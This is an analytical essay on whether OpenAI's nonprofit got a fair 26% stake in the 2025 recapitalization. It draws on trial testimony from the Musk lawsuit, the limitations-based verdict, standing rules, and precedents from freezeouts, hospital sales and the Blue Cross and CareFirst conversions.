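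The 2023 investment illustrates what an adequate evaluation would involve. Under the capped-profit structure, Microsoft's new money increased the amount investors would collect before the nonprofit received anything from its residual right. The nonprofit therefore gained only if the money made a very large success likely enough to outweigh that increase.

In a hypothetical example, investors and employees can collect at most $100 billion in total before a new investment. OpenAI has a 5% chance of eventually paying out $1 trillion, and otherwise it never pays out enough to reach the caps. The nonprofit's residual right is therefore worth 5% of $900 billion, or $45 billion. An investor then puts in $10 billion, with its return capped at six times that amount, which leaves the nonprofit $840 billion if OpenAI succeeds. The residual right rises to about $50 billion if the new money increases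 the chance of success to 6%, but falls to about $44 billion if the chance increases only to 5.2%. The nonprofit breaks even at just under 5.4%.

A board can't know these probabilities exactly, but it can ask someone to estimate them before it votes. Schizer complained that OpenAI's board hadn't done enough of this work. If he was right about 2023, the problem started before the nonprofit had dual directors, because the PBC and its board didn't exist yet. A board can also fail to evaluate a deal because it depends on managers for information. Tasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it. Altman denied trying to deceive the board.

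Schizer compared the facts that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume with the customary practices of nonprofits. This is a normal way to question an expert, but the resulting opinion is only as reliable as the assumed facts. Much of Schizer's criticism of the recapitalization fails if the board's financial advisers valued the old profit rights properly in 2025, but it holds if they looked only at what the new shares were worth.

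Custom also isn't the legal test, since the Kirby foundation's directors won *Oberly* without the customary fairness opinion.

### Coates on the size of the pie

OpenAI answered with John Coates, a Harvard Law School professor who specializes in corporate governance. He said Schizer was repeatedly wrong and had no quantitative analysis to support some of his opinions.

That is a strong objection to the claim that the nonprofit gave up significant value, but a weaker one to the claim that the board didn't evaluate the exchange. A board that approves a good price without checking it has still been careless, so the second claim has to be tested by looking at what the directors read and discussed.

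Musk's side could have tried to supply the missing numbers, since parties to a lawsuit can demand documents from each other. Its damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions and used that range to calculate what the defendants had wrongly gained. The judge let him testify over the defendants' objections, but even an accurate estimate of Musk's contribution wouldn't show what the charity's old profit rights were worth in October 2025.

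Coates mainly argued that outside investment had made the charity far richer. Lopatto's *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026) paraphrases him as preferring 30% of $200 billion to a much larger share of a much smaller pie. He conceded that the nonprofit would own more of the company if it had never taken investors' money. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he also told the jury that OpenAI had turned $60 million into $200 billion and that such growth is very rare.

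This is a good defense of creating the for-profit in 2019, and probably of taking Microsoft's money too. It is much weaker as a defense of the price of the 2025 exchange, because by then the nonprofit already had a claim on a very valuable company. Suppose its old rights were worth $200 billion just before the closing, and it traded them for $130 billion of stock. It would have lost $70 billion in the exchange, even though its holdings would still have grown more than 2,000-fold since 2019, from $60 million.

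The cross-examinations did little to clarify the fairness dispute. Schizer said he charged $1,500 an hour and had received between $300,000 and $375,000, and a lawyer for Microsoft attacked him for knowing nothing about AI. Lopatto reported that Musk's side also asked Coates about his pay. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that either expert had to defend a valuation of the nonprofit's old rights.

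### Hemel's survey of large charities

Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, looked at the 100 largest American charities and found that 92 had for-profit subsidiaries. He said it wasn't exceptional for a subsidiary to be larger than its parent, and that most of the charities he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its own.

The survey counters the objection that a charity shouldn't own a business. Hemel's evidence on control also supports OpenAI's claim that its nonprofit kept unusually strong powers. But counting subsidiaries doesn't show how a charity should divide a subsidiary's stock with outside investors. Mozilla and Newman's Own, two of his examples, belong entirely to their foundations, so they have no outside investors.

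Hershey is a closer comparison because a charitable trust controls it and the public owns much of its stock. But Hershey's trustees can look up the market price of a share before they sell one, which OpenAI's nonprofit couldn't do with its old profit rights.

A more relevant survey would cover charities that gave up a claim on a subsidiary's profits in return for stock. It would record who negotiated for each charity, whether those people also worked for the subsidiary, and how the parties valued the claim. There may be too few such deals for a useful sample, and OpenAI's would be by far the largest.

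### Whether $200 billion was enough

Randall Jackson, one of Microsoft's lawyers, raised the nonprofit's $200 billion stake with Schizer and asked whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied only that it could have had more money.

Schizer didn't name an unfunded part of the mission, and Jackson had a reasonable point about the short term. In March 2026, as Not For Private Gain noted, the nonprofit announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about 0.5% of a $200 billion stake, and a charity spending at that rate is limited more by staff and plans than by money.

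Whether a charity got a fair exchange depends on what it gave up and what it received, not on whether it has enough money for its needs. A charity with more money than it can spend can still sell an asset for half its value. The outcome in *Oberly* didn't depend on whether the Kirby foundation had enough money for its grants.

Molo argued in his closing that someone who robs a bank of $1 million can't defend himself by pointing out that he left $100 million behind. The comparison assumes that somebody took money from the charity, which Molo had to prove, but he was right that the size of what remains is no defense.

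Having enough money does bear on fairness in one way. The first $100 billion may do far more good than the tenth $100 billion, so a charity could sensibly accept a lower expected value in exchange for a more certain stake. That would help justify trading a claim on enormous profits for ordinary shares, but not accepting 26% if the other holders would have agreed to 30%, because the extra shares would be just as certain as the rest.

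Molo similarly asked Altman whether the nonprofit would have had much more if OpenAI had raised donations instead of making deals with Microsoft. Altman answered that he didn't believe he could have done anything to get much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit. That is very plausible for donations, but the board could also have asked for a larger share for the nonprofit in 2025. At OpenAI's later valuation of $852 billion, four more percentage points would have been worth about $34 billion.

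Extra money would also have been more useful to the nonprofit than Jackson's question implied. Bret Taylor testified at the same trial that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC does the AI research. A grantmaker works mainly by giving out money, and nothing requires the nonprofit to spend everything in the next few years.

### Why the verdict didn't settle the issue

The nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May to reach a unanimous verdict, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, so the decision legally belonged to the judge, who adopted its finding the same day and dismissed Musk's claims. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a lawsuit.

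OpenAI had argued that Musk's 2024 lawsuit was too late because any harm to him happened before 2021 and the deadlines for suing were two to three years. The recapitalization closed more than a year after he sued, so he can't have been late in challenging it. The jurors presumably saw it as a later step in something he should have challenged years before. So the verdict doesn't mean that the 2025 terms were fair or that a new lawsuit about them would be too late.

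The jurors also didn't decide whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the judge would issue a written ruling later. She dismissed the case because of the deadline, so she didn't need to address the charity's stake.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An appeal would mostly be about whether he sued in time. Even if he won, there would probably be another trial about his donations rather than a ruling on the 26%.

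### Who else could sue

Someone who wants to challenge the terms directly needs standing, the legal right to bring the case, which charity law gives to very few people.

The attorneys general have the clearest right to sue, and both kept some ability to act later. California's section 5233 gives the state's attorney general ten years to challenge self-dealing. That period would end in October 2035, if the section applies to a Delaware charity and a director had a material financial interest in the deal. Delaware judges usually start from a three-year period for claims that directors breached their duties, which would end in October 2028. Both offices have already declined to object, which is a larger obstacle than the deadlines because they would probably need new facts to change course.

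Either office could also authorize a relator to sue, and someone without a competing AI company would be a better candidate than Musk. But an official who has promised not to oppose the deal has little reason to let a relator challenge it.

The nonprofit's directors could sue, either through the nonprofit or, under California law, individually. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that directors who lose their seats during such a lawsuit can continue it, so a board can't end the case by replacing them. It isn't clear that a court would apply these rules to a Delaware corporation, and the directors are unlikely to sue anyway. Nine of the eleven also sit on the PBC's board. Zico Kolter doesn't, but he was on the board that unanimously approved the terms, and he testified in OpenAI's defense on safety. Paul Christiano isn't on the PBC's board either, and he joined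 after the deal, but he has given no sign of wanting to reopen it.

Other early donors might try Musk's approach. They would need evidence that their gifts came with conditions, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that even Musk, its most famous donor, had no such evidence. They would also face the same deadline if they complained about the company's original turn toward profit. A donor who complained only about the October 2025 terms would have more time but a weaker connection to the dispute, because a donation in 2016 doesn't normally give someone the right to challenge the charity's later deals.

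Members of the public are even less likely to be allowed to sue. Courts sometimes let a small, identifiable group of beneficiaries sue a charity, such as the residents of a home it runs, but "all of humanity" is far too broad to be such a group. Investors and employees could more easily sue over how the PBC treats them, but they have no reason to argue that the charity should have received some of their stock.

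The critics have therefore concentrated on persuading the attorneys general. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published a point-by-point assessment of OpenAI's compliance and asked them to watch it closely. The group also wanted to know whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer, which was still not public almost a year after the deal.

A successful challenger would still need a workable remedy. One possibility is to make the other holders give up their excess gains. In her pretrial order, Gonzalez Rogers relied on a California case in which investors had to surrender their profits because they had helped a company's founders breach their duties. But a challenger would have to prove that Microsoft or another holder knowingly helped the nonprofit's directors do something wrong. Showing that the holder negotiated hard for itself wouldn't be enough.

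It would be simpler for the PBC to issue new shares to the nonprofit. Raising the charity's stake from 26% to 30% would take new shares equal to about 5.7% of those already outstanding, and everyone else's percentage would shrink slightly. This dilution would be easier to justify while most shareholders are people who benefited from the 2025 terms. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its stock in 2027 or sooner. After that, part of the cost would fall on people who bought their shares at the market price and had nothing to do with the deal.

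## Whether procedure can replace a market test

Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's nonprofit asked unconnected buyers what they would pay for its old profit rights. The case that its 26% stake was fair therefore depends on how carefully the directors, their advisers and the two attorneys general handled the deal. Research on corporate buyouts gives this kind of evidence some support, since it suggests that outside stockholders get better prices when someone has real power to stop a deal. But the shares in those buyouts already had a market price, which the nonprofit's profit rights never had.

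### What an arm's-length sale reveals

Suppose a charity owns an asset that is worth $80 million to it. Three unconnected buyers would pay at most $90 million, $120 million and $140 million. In an open auction, bidding continues until the $120 million buyer drops out, so the charity gets slightly more than $120 million. If the charity negotiates only with the $140 million buyer, any price between $80 million and $140 million leaves both sides better off, and the result depends on who bargains harder.

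An honest appraiser might value the same asset at $100 million. A board that sold at that price would have followed a careful process and still lost about $20 million. The auction does better because buyers have to back their opinions with money and each knows that someone else may bid more.

An arm's-length seller can also refuse to sell. The $80 million floor in the example protects the charity only if its board would turn down a $70 million offer.

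A market test can undervalue an asset because outside buyers often know less than the owner and bid low to be safe. The highest bidder may also have plans that a charity can't accept. Delaware law doesn't always require a search for buyers, although the charity in *Oberly* was trading shares that already had a market price.

### Pricing the company and dividing it

Investors with money at stake valued OpenAI at $500 billion around the time the recapitalization closed. But they were pricing the whole company, so their valuation could not serve as a market test of what percentage the nonprofit should ask for.

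| Nonprofit's share | Value of the nonprofit's stake | Value of everyone else's stakes | Value of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | $80 billion | $420 billion | $500 billion |
| 26% | $130 billion | $370 billion | $500 billion |
| 36% | $180 billion | $320 billion | $500 billion |

A new investor who paid $5 billion would own 1% of the company in every row. That investor had little reason to care how the existing holders divided the rest, so the $500 billion price is consistent with all three splits. At that price, a 26% stake is worth $130 billion, but we can't tell from the price whether 26% was the right percentage.

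An extreme split could affect the company's value. If employees had received almost nothing, for example, many would have left. But it is much harder to see why investors would pay noticeably less for the company if the charity held 31% rather than 26%.

Even specialists found it hard to work out the charity's share from the company's valuation. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), a podcast host asked Rose Chan Loui, a UCLA expert on nonprofit law, how much of OpenAI's then $300 billion valuation an independent nonprofit should get. She said she had hoped the other host, the economist Luigi Zingales, could help her understand that part.

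To price the split, a market would have to value profits above the old caps separately from profits below them. Investors' demands give a rough clue to what the profits above the caps are worth. Transformer reported that the investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could get it back with 9% interest if OpenAI didn't change its structure within two years. Chan Loui reasoned that people who care about a 100-fold cap must expect to make far more than a trillion dollars.

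That clue suggests profits above the caps were worth something, but it doesn't show how much. Later investors had lower caps than the first investors, so they could have objected to their caps without expecting trillions in profits. The 2024 plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control, and investors may have wanted that change as much as the removal of the caps.

### Market checks for a charity that keeps control

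A seller can test the market in three main ways:

- It can hold an auction, in which several buyers bid against each other before the seller commits to one.
- It can sign a deal with one buyer but allow a period for rival bids, often called a go-shop, when it can look for a better offer.
- It can sell a small part to outsiders and use the price to value the rest.

An auction of the whole business didn't suit the nonprofit, which meant to keep control. The nonprofit also owned only some of the claims on the business, and Microsoft could have blocked a sale it disliked.

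A go-shop works best when there is a buyer to outbid, and the recapitalization had none. An outsider could still have offered cash for the nonprofit's profit rights while leaving the nonprofit in control. But few investors could raise $130 billion, and they would have wanted to read OpenAI's contracts and forecasts first, so the nonprofit would have had to start looking for bidders many months before SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025.

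Selling a small part would have been much more practical. Suppose investors had paid $1.3 billion for 1% of the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps. The whole right would then have been worth about $130 billion, or 26% of a $500 billion company. A price of $1.8 billion would have implied 36%, and a price of $0.8 billion 16%. The nonprofit would have kept its control and 99% of the right, and its bankers could have used a market price instead of guessing what the right was worth.

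Such a sale would have needed careful design, because by 2025 investors knew that OpenAI planned to exchange the profit rights for stock. A bidder who expected the charity to end up with 26% would have offered 1% of $130 billion, and that bid would have shown only what the bidder expected the insiders to agree to. The nonprofit could have avoided this by selling a contract that kept paying under the old formula after the recapitalization. This would have been inconvenient, because someone would have had to keep calculating payments under the old caps. Existing agreements might also have prevented such a contract.

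Buyers would have demanded a discount too, because the claim would be hard to resell and OpenAI's managers would know far more about it than the buyers did. Their bids would probably have been below the claim's value. A bid of $1.8 billion would therefore have been strong evidence that 26% was not enough, but a bid of $0.8 billion could have reflected the discount, so it would have been only weak evidence that 26% was generous.

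### The February 2025 offer

The nonprofit received one outside bid, in February 2025, when a group of investors led by Musk's AI company, xAI, offered $97.4 billion for its assets. OpenAI rejected the offer. Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*, reports that Taylor testified that the bid surprised him and that he thought an attempt by for-profit investors to acquire the nonprofit contradicted the spirit of Musk's lawsuit.

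The $97.4 billion offer deserves some weight because it was a formal proposal at a specific price. Meyer (2025), in *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama*, suggested that it might have set a floor for what the charity should receive. The offer was more than three times the $30 billion stake the Financial Times had reported a month earlier. Seven months after the bid, Taylor announced that the charity's stake would exceed $100 billion. Directors who had turned down $97.4 billion would have found it awkward to accept much less, though this doesn't show that the bid caused the increase.

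There are good reasons not to rely on the amount of the bid. Musk owned a competitor, and Altman said Musk was probably just trying to slow OpenAI down. The bidders could also expect a refusal, so they risked little by naming a high price. And they were bidding for all of the charity's assets, including any control that came with them, whereas in October the nonprofit gave up its profit rights and kept most of its control.

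It's also unclear how to apply the bid to a company whose value was rising so quickly. The offer was about 62% of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation from October 2024, but only 32% of the $300 billion that investors were reportedly discussing at the time of the bid. At a $500 billion valuation, those percentages would give the charity about $310 billion or $162 billion.

The board had sound reasons to refuse a sale to a rival. The law professor Jill Horwitz told Meyer that a business can buy a nonprofit's assets but not the nonprofit itself. The governance adviser Nell Minow said the board would need a non-financial reason to hand OpenAI to someone with different goals. Chan Loui added that if OpenAI said it was considering the bid, it would have to consider other unsolicited offers too.

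A market check would have required other offers, but the directors could have learned something from Musk's bid without inviting more. Minow advised Taylor to bring in expert consultants to examine the options. Such consultants could have worked out what the bidders thought they were buying and how much of the price was for control. OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone did this analysis.

### What committees and votes do to prices

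The best evidence on whether a good process can replace a market test comes from freezeouts, in which a controlling stockholder buys out everyone else. An auction seldom works in these deals because the controller can refuse to sell its own shares, so outsiders have little reason to bid. Special committees and votes by the other stockholders are supposed to substitute for the auction.

A 2001 Delaware ruling accidentally created a useful comparison between two ways for a controller to carry out a freezeout. A merger needed the board's approval and faced entire fairness review. In a tender offer, the controller asked the other stockholders directly to sell, and after the ruling judges would generally leave the offer alone unless the controller coerced or misled the stockholders.

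Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard law professor, found in *Post-Siliconix Freeze-Outs* that controllers paid less, on average, when they used tender offers instead of mergers. Harvard Law School (2004) reported that an early draft covered 96 deals. Controllers had to raise their offers by 18.1% in mergers but by only 7.2% in tender offers.

In a 2005 opinion, a Delaware judge suggested treating the two forms alike. *The Effect of Delaware Doctrine on Freezeout Structure & Outcomes* (Restrepo and Subramanian, 2015) compared freezeouts of Delaware companies before and after the opinion, using deals announced between June 2001 and May 2013.

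| | Tender offers, before | Mergers, before | Tender offers, after | Mergers, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of deals | 24 | 55 | 13 | 53 |
| Deals with a special committee | 92% | 95% | 92% | 98% |
| Average increase from first to final offer | 9% | 20% | 22% | 16% |
| Average premium over the share price 30 days earlier | 19% | 46% | 47% | 37% |

Tender offers started with a clear disadvantage, which disappeared after the opinion. The change can't be due to more boards forming committees, because more than 90% of deals in every column had one. More likely, a committee could bargain better when the controller needed its approval or expected a judge to examine the price.

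This reading needs some caution because the later period had only 13 tender offers and controllers chose which form to use. The gap also closed partly because mergers got worse for stockholders. Their market-adjusted returns around the announcement fell from about 41% to 20% in mergers but rose only from 18% to 22% in tender offers. Subramanian had also given an affidavit for the stockholders suing in the 2005 case.

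The same data can't show how much a committee by itself raises returns. In the main analysis, deals with a committee had returns about 21 percentage points higher. But only seven of the 145 deals lacked one, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when Restrepo and Subramanian included companies whose shares rarely traded. None of those seven boards had a director independent of the controller. OpenAI's nonprofit may have been close to that position.

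Requiring votes by outside stockholders did not clearly raise prices. Restrepo and Subramanian found no clear relation between returns and the share of outside stockholders who had to approve. In *Judicial Deference, Procedural Protections, and Deal Outcomes in Freezeout Transactions*, Restrepo (2018) found that votes became normal in merger freezeouts after Delaware's courts began rewarding controllers who used both a committee and a vote, but prices didn't rise.

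Restrepo argues that judges had already been protecting these stockholders, so the vote mostly replaced one safeguard with another. His results also fit the simpler view that votes don't do much, and he calls the results preliminary because freezeouts are uncommon. If his explanation is right, though, a charity with neither a vote nor a likely court case is in a weak position.

Companies also tend to use these safeguards when the law rewards doing so. Restrepo and Subramanian (2026) found in *Declining MOM Conditions in Freezeout Transactions and the MOOM Alternative* that the share of freezeouts with a vote by outside stockholders fell from about 80% to about 45% after three rulings in 2022 and 2023 made such votes less attractive to controllers. Restrepo and Subramanian think this was a change for the worse, because a committee and a vote together resemble the approvals in an arm's-length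 deal.

Bates, Lemmon and Linck (2005) were more optimistic in *Shareholder Wealth Effects and Bid Negotiation in Freeze-Out Deals*. They found that outside stockholders received more than their proportional share of the gains from freezeouts, and concluded that the law and economic incentives were enough to deter self-dealing.

All of this evidence comes from companies whose shares traded before the deal, so Restrepo, Subramanian and the others could measure a premium, and the committees could start bargaining from the market price. A committee for OpenAI's nonprofit would have had to work out the value of the old profit right itself and then get the other holders to accept it. The studies support giving someone the power to refuse a deal, but they can't show that such a person would have found the right percentage stake for the nonprofit.

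### Hospital sales

Hospital sales are closer to OpenAI's case in one respect, because the seller is often a charity. *Hospital Conversions* (Sloan, Taylor and Conover, 2000) explains why such a seller might accept too little. Communities rarely sell a hospital, so they lack experience, and the terms cover much more than price. Insiders may also care about keeping their jobs or getting shares in the new business.

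Sloan and his colleagues examined ten hospital deals in North and South Carolina and tested the price by estimating the buyer's rate of return. If the buyer earns much more than its cost of capital, it probably paid too little. The method needs years of cash flow forecasts, and only two of the hospitals would release their financial statements.

*Are Nonprofits Efficient?* (Gertler and Kuan, 2004) used actual sale prices and found that the market for hospitals was competitive, so nonprofit hospitals did not sell too cheaply. Competition can protect an inexperienced seller because a buyer who offers too little loses the hospital to someone else. OpenAI's nonprofit lacked this protection because nobody was competing for its profit rights.

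Share prices are another possible test. If a hospital chain's shares jump when it buys from a charity, investors may think it got a bargain, and smaller jumps after a state starts reviewing sales would suggest that the review raised prices. Leone, Van Horn and Wedig (2005) examined this question for nonprofit hospitals in *Abnormal returns and the regulation of nonprofit hospital sales and conversions*. The approach would be difficult to use for OpenAI because Microsoft's investors were reacting to its new stake, a $250 billion cloud commitment and new technology rights all at once, and most of the other stakes belonged to people or firms with no share price.

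### Blue Cross of California

Health insurers are closer parallels because several were charities that became companies. Blue Cross of California converted in the 1990s and became WellPoint Health Networks. The state regulator hired independent consultants to help value the company and advise on what should happen to its charitable assets, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). The assets went to two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, as cash and stock in the new company.

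The independent valuation gave the regulator a figure that didn't come from the people running the business. Delaware's attorney general did something similar when she hired Moelis.

California also did more to select the people who would manage the California Endowment's money than either state did for OpenAI's nonprofit. Executive search firms helped find the Endowment's directors, in a process that Community Catalyst calls extremely thorough. OpenAI's nonprofit kept its existing board, so the people who had accepted the charity's stake became responsible for managing it.

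Cash is useful in a conversion because someone has to pay it and its value doesn't depend on a forecast. OpenAI's nonprofit received only stock and a right to more stock. That was understandable for a company trying to raise capital, but it meant the other holders could satisfy the charity by dividing the equity, without paying cash.

### CareFirst

In November 2001, WellPoint offered $1.37 billion for CareFirst, a nonprofit that ran Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware, Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. CareFirst held its assets in trust for the people of Maryland, and the money from the sale would have gone to a new health charity, according to ThinkAdvisor's *WellPoint Gives Up on CareFirst Deal* (2003).

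Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, CareFirst had held an auction. WellPoint was bidding against Trigon, an insurer with no connection to it. But the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) found problems at nearly every stage:

- CareFirst's board didn't get a formal valuation before inviting bids in February 2001. It received formal legal advice on its duties only that same month.
- CareFirst treated the two bidders differently. Just before the final offers, their rankings on some important issues changed with little or no explanation.
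- The board put a lot of weight on getting seats on the buyer's board, which may have lowered the price.
- The board ranked Trigon's bid lower largely because of "social issues", a dealmakers' term for matters such as jobs and who will run the combined company.
- CareFirst relied on the state's review to set the price.

ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003) reported that Steven Larsen, Maryland's insurance commissioner, said the auction "appeared designed to, and did, end in a tie on price". Two unconnected buyers had bid real money, but the charity still didn't benefit from competition. A market check needs an honest seller, so it can't fully replace a good process either.

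Larsen found that CareFirst's top executives would have made $119 million from the merger, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003). The board's advisers had conflicts too, including its investment bank, Credit Suisse First Boston. The board had received advice that WellPoint's price was fair.

Independent valuations put CareFirst at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, according to the Maryland General Assembly. That was 24% to 31% more than WellPoint had offered. No buyer had agreed to pay that much, but Larsen could compare these estimates with the fairness advice.

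He also held 15 days of hearings between March 2002 and February 2003 and collected sworn testimony from CareFirst's executives, its banker and two executives at Trigon. He used this evidence to reconstruct how the board had chosen the winning bidder. A valuation alone could have shown that the price was low, but not that management had wanted other things from the buyer.

The hearings and expert reports also tested CareFirst's reason for selling. Its consultants had told the board that CareFirst needed to grow, and its bankers had said that staying a nonprofit was not viable. The investment firm Blackstone, however, concluded that CareFirst could meet its capital spending needs and had more cash available than the consultants had estimated. So the charity could realistically have declined to sell.

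Larsen rejected the conversion in March 2003, saying that the price was too low and that the board had breached its duty. WellPoint gave up a month later. The Delaware Department of Insurance (2016) records that Maryland's governor signed a law in May that barred CareFirst from converting for at least five years. The law also replaced the board.

Because of the decision, Maryland never got the $1.37 billion health charity, but the public kept a nonprofit insurer that independent experts thought was worth more. Community Catalyst's *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) said the ruling set important new precedents for how states review such deals.

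### What carries over to OpenAI

| Safeguard | Use in the health-plan cases | Could it have worked for OpenAI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuation from outside the company | Regulators had one in both cases, and Maryland's figures became public | Yes. Delaware hired Moelis but published no figure |
| Hearings with sworn testimony | 15 days for CareFirst | Yes, with some sessions closed to protect business secrets |
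| Bids from unconnected buyers | Two bidders for CareFirst | Only for a part of the profit rights, if the charity was to keep control |
| Approval by an official before closing | CareFirst needed it | Probably only with a new law |
| New directors to look after the charity's money | The California Endowment | Yes, but the nonprofit would have had to separate its money from its control |

Hearings would have been the easiest addition. Neither attorney general is known to have held any, although Delaware's review lasted more than a year. Taylor could have explained under oath who negotiated for the charity, and the nonprofit's bankers could have explained how likely they assumed enormous profits to be. Both could have discussed product plans and forecasts in a closed session.

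Maryland's approval rule is harder to copy. CareFirst couldn't convert unless Larsen found that the deal was in the public interest, so any serious doubt about the price favored the charity. Jennings and Bonta had to be ready to sue to stop OpenAI, and doubt about the price gave them a reason not to. A judge would probably have made the directors prove that the deal was fair, but only after one of them sued.

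The CareFirst review also suggests that an official could have used existing powers to ask OpenAI what would happen if the nonprofit said no. OpenAI argued that investors wouldn't fund it under the old caps. Its case was stronger than CareFirst's, because it needed far more money and its investors had put their conditions in writing. Still, an independent expert could have estimated how much OpenAI could raise with higher caps, or with ordinary shares for new investors only. That estimate would have shown how much the nonprofit could demand without losing the investment. Moelis may have done this work, but Delaware hasn't published it.

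The California Endowment's new board suggests a way to get an independent negotiator without selling the company. Chan Loui proposed making OpenAI's nonprofit completely separate and giving it the full market value of its interest, so that it could pursue the mission independently and even fund another AI developer. The nonprofit would have had to give up control of OpenAI, which many critics considered more valuable than the money.

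A compromise would have been for the existing nonprofit to keep control but transfer its profit rights to a separate charity before the talks began. The original board would have kept its power over safety, while directors with no future role at the PBC bargained over the stock. Those directors could have refused 26% without starting a dispute with a company they were about to help run. However, the nonprofit would have had less money of its own, and the two charities might have disagreed about the mission.
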